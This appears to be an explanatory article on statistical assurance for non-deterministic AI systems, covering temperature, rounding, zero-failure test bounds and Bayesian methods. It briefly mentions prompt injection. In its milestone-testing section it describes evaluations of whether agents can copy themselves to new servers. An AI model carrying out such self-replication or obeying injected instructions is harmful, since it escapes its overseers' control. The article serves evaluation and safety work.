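# Assurance and Risk Assessment for Non-Deterministic AI Systems with Short Track Records

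## Unpredictable outputs and short operating records

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long provided it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, whose parts behave in known ways and whose designs change slowly. Many AI systems differ in both respects. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can work out from its internals how it will answer a new one. Its developer may also replace it within months. Companies and governments still have to decide whether to release such a system, to whom, and with what limits.

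### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A gas boiler in a family house illustrates the basic terms. The possibility that it leaks carbon monoxide is a *hazard*. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, adapting the definition from a US military standard. *Risk* combines the severity of the harm with its probability. If a leak counts as the failure and a day of heating as one use, the *failure probability* is the chance that a day drawn from the boiler's real pattern of use, including cold snaps and skipped services, ends in a leak.

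The family pays for a yearly inspection to make a leak less likely and fits an alarm to make one less deadly. Both are *safeguards*. The risk that remains, including that of a leak while the alarm's battery is flat, is the *residual risk*. It never reaches zero, so Kapusta and colleagues ask only whether it is acceptable.

Assurance supplies grounds for believing a claim about a system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for a numerical claim, such as that a harmful behaviour occurs no more than once in a million uses, backed by reasons good enough that later experience will very probably confirm it. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, points out that whether such a rate is tolerable depends on exposure. At that rate, a prototype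 that runs a thousand times will almost certainly never show the failure, while a service used ten million times a day will show it about ten times a day.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The word "unpredictable" covers at least three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The narrowest is that a system gives different outputs for the same input. This is what "non-deterministic" means.

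Even a system that follows a fixed rule can surprise its users, because it has too many possible inputs for anyone to check. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Ordinary software has too many inputs to test as well, but an engineer can read its code and reason about whole classes of input at once. Kapusta and colleagues note that neural networks typically have no formal theory to guarantee their behaviour, and that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

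Finally, a system's behaviour can change while the product keeps its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) observes that cloud providers may put a new version behind an existing model name without notice. The system's surroundings change too. An *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email or a program that runs code, depends on web pages and databases that other people edit. An attacker can also search for inputs on which the system fails, or hide instructions in material that it reads (prompt injection). Failure rates from ordinary use are then a poor guide, because the attacker chooses the input.

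### Where run-to-run variation comes from

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities: a token's probability is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all tokens. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator can often choose. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps after a refund request:

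| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

If denying the request counts as a failure, changing only the temperature raises the chance of failure from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. Test results at one temperature therefore do not carry over to another.

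As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, so "temperature zero" in practice means always picking the most probable token. On most services the output is still not repeatable, because of rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

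*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order changes from one run to the next. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The same prompt can get slightly different scores an hour later because other people's traffic has changed. If two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and the rest of the output then builds on different text. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same graphics chip, gives identical results, and a server with exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in random order. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on repeatable output,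 also traces the variation to rounding combined with changing batches.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

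Both birthplaces are correct, and one prompt to one model cannot show how often such differences matter. They sometimes do: Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the effect can invalidate a whole benchmark procedure that ignores it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding changes the probabilities themselves, so the effect may also occur at higher temperatures.

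A changed token in a chatbot's reply often changes only the phrasing, but an agent turns its text into actions. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query for customers marked "active" differs by only a few tokens from one for customers marked "active" or "pending", but the two return different people. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, five times per task. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer the setting. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 had modest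 scores at best, and smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better.

### Randomness with known odds

This randomness does not rule out assurance. Anyone with access to a model can run one prompt ten thousand times and learn fairly well how often the answer is harmful. But that estimate may not hold for other prompts, and a model in service receives new inputs all day. Even rewording a familiar request can change the result. Rabanser and colleagues found many models still sensitive to rewordings that kept the meaning of the instructions, although the same agents mostly handled broken tools well.

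Making a model repeatable leaves this problem where it was. The failure probability is an average over the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs that the system meets in real use: for each input, multiply how often it comes up by the chance that the system fails on it, then add the results. Repeatability forces every one of those chances to be either 0 or 1. For an untried input it does not reveal which, and it need not make the total any smaller. A system that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has the same failure probability as one that fails every time on 1% of prompts. (The two do call for different handling. A second attempt usually rescues a user of the former and never rescues a user of the latter.)

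Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that repeatable output does harm. They argue that a test that takes only the most probable answer to each prompt misses the rare dangerous answers that sampling would eventually produce, and that an exploit that works once on a repeatable system works every time. Their point about testing is right if the released system samples, because the test then covers a different system from the one in use. If the released system is also repeatable, each tested prompt has only one answer, so any danger the test misses lies in the untested prompts. Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeatability for a more modest, practical reason. It helps engineers find which software change altered an agent's behaviour and reconstruct incidents.

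Before chatbots were in wide use, Johnson (2018) argued in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* that AI had made likelihood and consequence hard to reason about. Safety engineers had used these two quantities for more than forty years to allocate limited resources, and standards such as IEC 61508 had extended the method to software. Although the paper's subtitle mentions non-determinism, its abstract attributes the difficulty to new situations, in which a control program must rely on past training examples.

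### The usual supports of engineering assurance

Confidence in a dangerous machine normally rests on a specification, an understanding of the design, testing and a long service record. A gas boiler has all four. Its maker works to a written standard, a heating engineer can explain why the gas shuts off when the flame goes out, a laboratory has tested the model, and thousands of identical units have run for many winters.

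In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers specify a system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the environment, including the weather and how often sensors break, and state what the system must do there. They look for circumstances that could cause harm and write safety requirements to eliminate those circumstances or make them rare enough. They check that the requirements cover the hazards, specify a design, verify the design and the finished software against the requirements, and set out the whole argument in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a verification failure. The accidents come from requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

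This is difficult for general-purpose models, because their developers do not know the environment in which the models will be used. One model may draft wedding speeches and summarise medical records, so whoever builds a product on it must do the hazard analysis. Dstl warns that even a single product may have vague requirements, with the training data partly taking their place. Test results on individual parts then do not add up to a convincing case for the whole.

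Understanding of the design probably weakens the most. The usual target for critical computer-controlled systems is less than one failure in a billion demands, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's report on dependability. Testing cannot establish so low a rate, so confidence has to come from near-complete knowledge of how the system works. They consider such knowledge infeasible at present for machine learning, whose inner workings emerge from training on examples. They propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that check its behaviour. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they accordingly want engineers to assure the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". The approach suits cases with a simple check, such as a cap on the size of a refund. It is harder to apply to a self-driving car, because the checking component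 must also recognise other vehicles and so may need AI itself.

Testing is still useful, but assurance has to rely on it more than before. Doubling the number of failure-free tests only halves the upper limit they place on the failure probability, so testing falls far short of demonstrating the targets set in older industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aeroplane.

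Time on the market is a poor measure of how much a new model has been used, since a popular chatbot can pass a billion uses quickly. An *operating record* needs counts of both uses and failures. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), many wrong answers go unreported and the amount of use is rarely recorded. Pan and colleagues also hold that evidence expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change, and Dstl likewise calls for new tests after any change to data, algorithm or hardware. Applied strictly, this would reset the record to zero with every update. That seems too harsh for a small revision, although even a small revision may have large effects.

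### The evidence that remains

An assessor of a new model therefore works with several kinds of evidence. Each bears on a different question, and none is enough on its own to determine the residual risk.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| A run of tests without failures | How high could the failure probability still be? |
| Prior knowledge and the records of earlier versions | What may an assessor reasonably believe before the new tests begin? |
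| Forecasts from test data | How common will failures be that are too rare to appear in testing? |
| Evaluations before release (planned tests with a defined way of scoring) | What can the system do, and how often does it fail on chosen tasks? |
| Red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries) | What can an attacker make the system do, and with how much effort? |
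| Operating records and incidents | What goes wrong in real use, and how often? |
| Security teams' analysis of threats | Who might attack, by what route, and how much damage could follow? |

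## What a run of tests without failures can prove

Suppose a shop tests a new customer-service agent on 3,000 requests and sees no failures. This result makes a high failure probability implausible, but the probability may still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

### Three divided by n

Let p be the failure probability. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually discard every value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

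(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For the shop's 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs are too few to show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.7% chance.

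The figure 3/n is a 95% confidence bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the failure probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tested agent's failure probability is below the bound. That claim also needs a prior, meaning the assessor's beliefs about the failure probability before the tests.

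More confidence takes more tests. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, so claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 clean runs. A single failure has a similar effect, because it raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The shop would then need about 4,700 tests to make the claim it could have made after 3,000 clean ones.

### What has to be true

Multiplying the probabilities together is correct only if each test is an independent draw. Suppose the 3,000 runs were 100 repeats of 30 requests, and the agent's success depends almost entirely on the request rather than on chance. Then the shop has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

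The requests must also be a random sample from the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that one program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. Even small differences matter with language models. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a finding that minor changes in a prompt's form make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. If the shop's staff wrote 3,000 tidy requests, the bound applies only to requests of that kind.

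The bound also applies only to the version that the shop tested. If the agent fails on test 2,500, an engineer repairs it, and it passes the last 500 tests, the bound for the repaired agent is 0.6%, based on those 500 tests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the earlier tests do not simply carry over because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time again. Zhao and colleagues describe one situation in which a constant failure rate may be a fair first approximation despite updates. A self-driving car may have a simple safety subsystem that stops it when the main software errs. If that subsystem prevents most accidents, changes to the main software may have little effect on the overall failure rate, though an update can still produce errors that the subsystem does not catch.

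Finally, the bound of 3/n assumes that graders notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of the failures, a clean record limits d × p, and the bound on p rises to 3/(dn). If they notice half of the failures, the bound doubles. If they never notice a certain type of failure, such as a polite and plausible misstatement of the refund policy, the tests put no limit on how often it occurs.

These conditions rarely hold exactly. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the calculation anyway, arguing that a claim is overoptimistic if it would fail even in the best possible conditions. That seems right, and it makes the bound more dependable for rejecting a safety claim than for accepting one.

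### Weighting the tests by real use

When the mix of cases in a test differs from the mix in use, a tester who knows the real mix can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by multiplying the accuracy for each animal by that animal's real share and adding the results.

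The same correction works for failure rates, but it weakens the bound. Suppose 2,900 of the shop's clean tests were routine questions and 100 were refund disputes, while in real use the two are equally common. Disputes could fail about 3% of the time without making the clean record implausible. Since they make up half of all uses, the bound on the overall failure probability is about 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% calculated from the 3,000 tests without the correction. In general, the bound is roughly three times the largest ratio of a category's share of real use to its number of clean tests. If the test mix matches real use, this reduces to 3/n. A category with no tests could fail every time, so its whole share of real use is added to the bound.

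Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers must recalculate significance levels after re-weighting. The categories must also be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, which Wiesbrock concedes can hardly be achieved systematically. Even a correct average can hide a much higher failure rate for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in a hundred million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets a target of one in a hundred million, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

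### Targets of one in a billion

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for such a rate. They took a system with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in about ten billion hours on average, and calculated how long a tester would wait for the first one:

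| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times are optimistic, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence from a run without failures would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

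They found one case in which testing is feasible. The calculation above fits a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second. A system that receives an input only now and then has fewer chances to fail during a mission, so each input may carry a higher failure probability and the tester needs fewer of them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test times for the same target are:

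| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

An emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, is closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. But Butler and Finelli caution that the application fixes the rate of inputs, so the tester cannot change it. They add that slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is too short, and that checking the answer also takes time, often more than producing it.

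The 16-day test consists of about 14 million trials. An AI agent that needs five minutes for each task would take about 130 years to finish that many. A thousand copies would take seven weeks, and copying a model is far easier than building another flight computer. But someone would still have to devise 14 million realistic tasks and grade the results.

Finding and repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Testers find the frequent faults first, and those that remain take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control system. When its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, the testers had run it for 22 times that long, and when the estimate reached 1,054 units, they had run it for 70 times that long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once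 in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six experimental programs to the aviation target. The last repair alone would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that an observer with no prior beliefs who sees a period without failures should expect an even chance that the next failure comes within another period of the same length. Such an observer must see a billion hours without failures to have an even chance of a billion more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failures must, in effect, believe before testing that the system can run that long.

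Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their conclusion. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of one in ten million demands, and the one for a newer reactor design needed one in a billion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was doubtful whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that they had set no fixed limit to what testing can show, although other authors had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set none because what is feasible depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the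 standard IEC 61508 similarly states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, and it highly recommends such testing at its most demanding safety level.

The safety target for cars is less strict. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving vehicles. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered roughly that distance, but in commercial service rather than before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to make the same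 comparison for injury rates.

A perfect record is unlikely over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive before that rate could be measured to within 20%. The measurement would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They observe that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars get safer.

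### A proposal that uses a looser bound

Levy and Perl would nevertheless like regulators to certify AI systems against numerical limits. An authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which that limit applies. The developer would test the system under those conditions, and the system would pass if an upper bound on its failure rate fell below the limit. Any material update would require a new test. Their example is the camera system of an automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. Elsewhere they pair a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They divide the total risk among conditions such as glare and scratched lenses, weighting each by how often it occurs, so the calculation includes the operational profile.

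The test adds random disturbances to each of many images, estimates the chance that the system will misread that image, and averages these scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, then limits how far the true average may lie above the measured one. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the gap is t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). If every score is zero, setting this expression to 0.05 gives a bound of √(3/(2n)). For 3,000 tests that is 2.2%, or 22 times the exact figure, and the difference grows with stricter targets:

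| Claim | Clean tests needed, exact formula | Clean tests needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion at 99% confidence | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than the exact formula because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that vary as much as coin tosses. Pass-or-fail scores vary far less when failures are rare. But Hoeffding's inequality also covers fractional scores, like those in Levy and Perl's test, while the exact formula applies only to counts of passes and failures.

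Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to abandon models that are safe enough. At their own target, a laboratory running a million tests a second would need about 73,000 years, so no system could earn the certificate this way, however safe it was. The target is also per hour, while the test measures errors per image. A camera that reads ten images a second makes 36,000 readings an hour, so the limit for each reading would have to be even stricter if every misreading counted as a failure. Counting passes and failures and using the exact formula would remove most of the excess tests for moderate targets, but running 4.6 billion realistic tests and grading them correctly would still be very hard.

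### Tasks with many steps

Some tests check whether an agent has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to a new server. Success is the harmful outcome in these tests, so a clean record is one in which the agent never succeeds. The agent might have to open an account, rent a server, install software and start the copy. Complete successes are so rare that a tester could run the whole task many times and learn little. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues therefore divided such tasks into milestones. They set up the situation an agent would face at the start of each milestone and ran the agent from there several times.

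A developer who releases an agent also needs to know how likely it is to complete the whole task in a long series of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Their main example has four milestones and ten unsuccessful runs at each. They ask how many attempts the agent may make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence.

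The calculation begins like the one for a single test. If the chances of passing the four milestones are p₁ to p₄, the probability that all forty runs fail is the product of the four values (1 − pᵢ), raised to the tenth power. The calculation excludes every combination that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the rest, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is greatest when the four chances are equal, at about 8.8% each, which gives 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

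Suppose every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. The agent then needs four successes in a row to complete the task. In a series of B attempts, such a run can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possible positions. The chance of completion is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1 in 100 up to B = 169. Adding up the positions overstates the risk a little, because a new run can start only after the previous one has broken off. A computer-assisted proof that allows for this raises the limit on B to 185, the most that the method can certify from this record.

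Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It then needs four successes anywhere in a series of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the probability of at least four successes exceeds 1 in 100 at eleven attempts. The same forty runs therefore certify only ten attempts, which is barely more than two error-free passes through the task.

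Additional testing helps far more in one case than in the other:

| Unsuccessful runs at each of four milestones | Attempts certified if the agent returns to the start | Attempts certified if it keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Many real tasks resemble the right-hand column. For example, an agent that has rented a server still has it when the next step goes wrong. Other tasks have checkpoints that save some of the progress. For these, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the most efficient test plan concentrates on the stretches between checkpoints that the agent is unlikely to complete even with all its allowed attempts, and divides the runs about equally among the milestones in those stretches. Stretches that the agent would almost certainly complete by retrying need hardly any testing.

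The example uses a real record from Phuong and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, models now long out of date, on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Using a Bayesian method with a uniform prior, Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700. They gave no guarantee for a series of trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their own figures as a conditional calculation, not as a finding about the Gemini models.

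The main condition is that the agent's measured chance of success from a prepared situation is at least as high as its chance at that milestone in real use, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it. In real use, an agent that opened the account itself may have useful notes that the prepared situation lacks, learn from its mistakes, or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone-based estimates could understate how often agents completed the whole task.

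A shared cause can break the assumption even when the average success rates are correct. Suppose that in one series out of ten the agent happens to find an approach that works at every step, and in the other nine nothing works. Tests that each start from scratch would show a 10% chance of success at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, multiplying gives a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

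Complete runs from the real starting point would avoid the assumption, but success in them is rare, which is the reason for using the milestone method. A developer could partly check the assumption on easier tasks by comparing how often the agent passes a milestone after reaching it unaided with how often it passes the same milestone from a prepared start.

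## Using prior knowledge and the records of earlier versions

The bound of 3/n uses only the test results. The shop may also have run an earlier version of its agent for a year, or have put a hard cap on refunds. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the tests. The assessor starts with a prior, which spreads belief over the possible values of the failure probability. Each value then gains or loses weight according to how probable it makes the test results. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a failure probability of 1 in 100 has lost nearly all its weight, because at that rate the tests would almost certainly have produced a failure.

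### When the prior decides the answer

Many assessors take their prior from the beta family, a set of curves that make the calculation easy. A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, which act like a failures and b successes that the assessor has already seen. After n tests with k failures, the expected failure probability is (a + k)/(a + b + n). For 3,000 tests, three such priors give:

| Prior | Estimate after 300 failures | Estimate after no failures |
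|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (the "uniform" prior) | 10% | 1 in 3,000 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 (the "Jeffreys" prior) | 10% | 1 in 6,000 |
| a = 0.01, b = 1 | 10% | 1 in 300,000 |

The choice of prior hardly matters after 300 failures, but it changes the estimate by a factor of 100 when there are none. The last prior gives a 79% chance, before any test, that the failure probability is below one in ten billion, even though it looks like a small variation on the first. An assessor who picks it for convenience has assumed most of what the tests were supposed to show. Zhao and colleagues' main complaint about ordinary Bayesian assessment is that a complete prior contains beliefs that the assessor does not hold and cannot justify, and that the conclusion depends on those beliefs when failures are rare.

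### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs an assessor can defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced it with the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. During licensing, experts could not agree that the station's main computer-based protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough. Some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of the stricter figure could treat the looser one as certain.

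Bishop and colleagues worked out how confident an assessor must be in a bound on the failure probability before using a given figure as safe. An assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands must still allow for a 1% chance that it fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be just over 1%. Using 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure on belief alone would take 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound. Failure-free tests help quickly because they rule out the most extreme possibilities. Someone 99% confident in a bound of 1 in 2,000 must allow for a failure probability of about 1 in 95 before testing, but only about 1 in 1,750 after 50 failure-free demands.

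Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to claims such as "we are 95% confident that the failure probability is at most p". It has four steps:

1. The assessor names a target, ε, stricter than the claim, and states a confidence θ that the system meets it.
2. The assessor states a floor that the failure probability cannot beat. A car with perfect software can still have a burst tyre.
3. Of all the priors that agree with these statements, the calculation finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test results.
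4. The assessor reports that confidence.

After a clean record, the worst prior has only two points. All of the weight θ lies exactly at the target, because any lower failure probability would explain the clean record better and so raise confidence. The rest lies just above p, the value that breaks the claim while making a clean record as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then reduces to one line, in which c is the guaranteed confidence in the claim:

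c/(1 − c) ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose the shop is 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which takes about 830 clean runs instead of 3,000. If the shop starts with only 10% confidence, it needs about 5,700 clean runs.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues took the claim that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a target 100 times stricter. With 90% prior confidence in the target, the claim needs 69 million miles without a death. With 10% it needs 476 million. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior, gave 275 million, and by the formula above an assessor who starts at even odds needs about the same. (The two methods mean different things by 95%, but either figure can serve as the threshold for a decision.)

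*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares the method with a beta prior that fits the same stated belief, 75% confidence in a limit of 1 in 100,000. With the paper's settings, 10,000 clean tests would give more than 99% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000 under the beta prior and about 88% under the worst prior. The extra confidence comes entirely from the shape of the beta curve.

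Assessors do not have to believe the two-point prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's actual beliefs are the stated constraints, and that the worst prior is only the least favourable prior that satisfies them. The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated, so a confidence limit and an expected failure rate have different ones. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them gives answers that are too optimistic.

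A clean record, however long, cannot support a claim stricter than the target ε. The assessor has said only that the system probably meets ε, so the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief gives no probability to values below ε, and clean tests have nothing there to increase. An assessor could add a second belief about a stricter figure, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts judge such extremes very poorly. Bishop and colleagues prefer to give some probability to the system having no faults. Enough clean tests can then bring confidence that it has none arbitrarily close to certainty. Giving some probability to faultlessness is reasonable for a simple protection system with a formally verified design, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a language model.

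### After a failure

The floor affects the result only after a failure, but then its effect is large. In the car example, the floor is one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal crash, so a single death is strong evidence against it, and the worst prior then puts the favourable weight at the floor instead of the target. Under the full formula, one death raises the distance needed for the human-level claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

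The detail in the log then matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and a coarse log might record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference to the number of clean decisions required until a failure occurs, but it can then make an enormous difference. In one of their cases, the failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to recover the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who does not know it.

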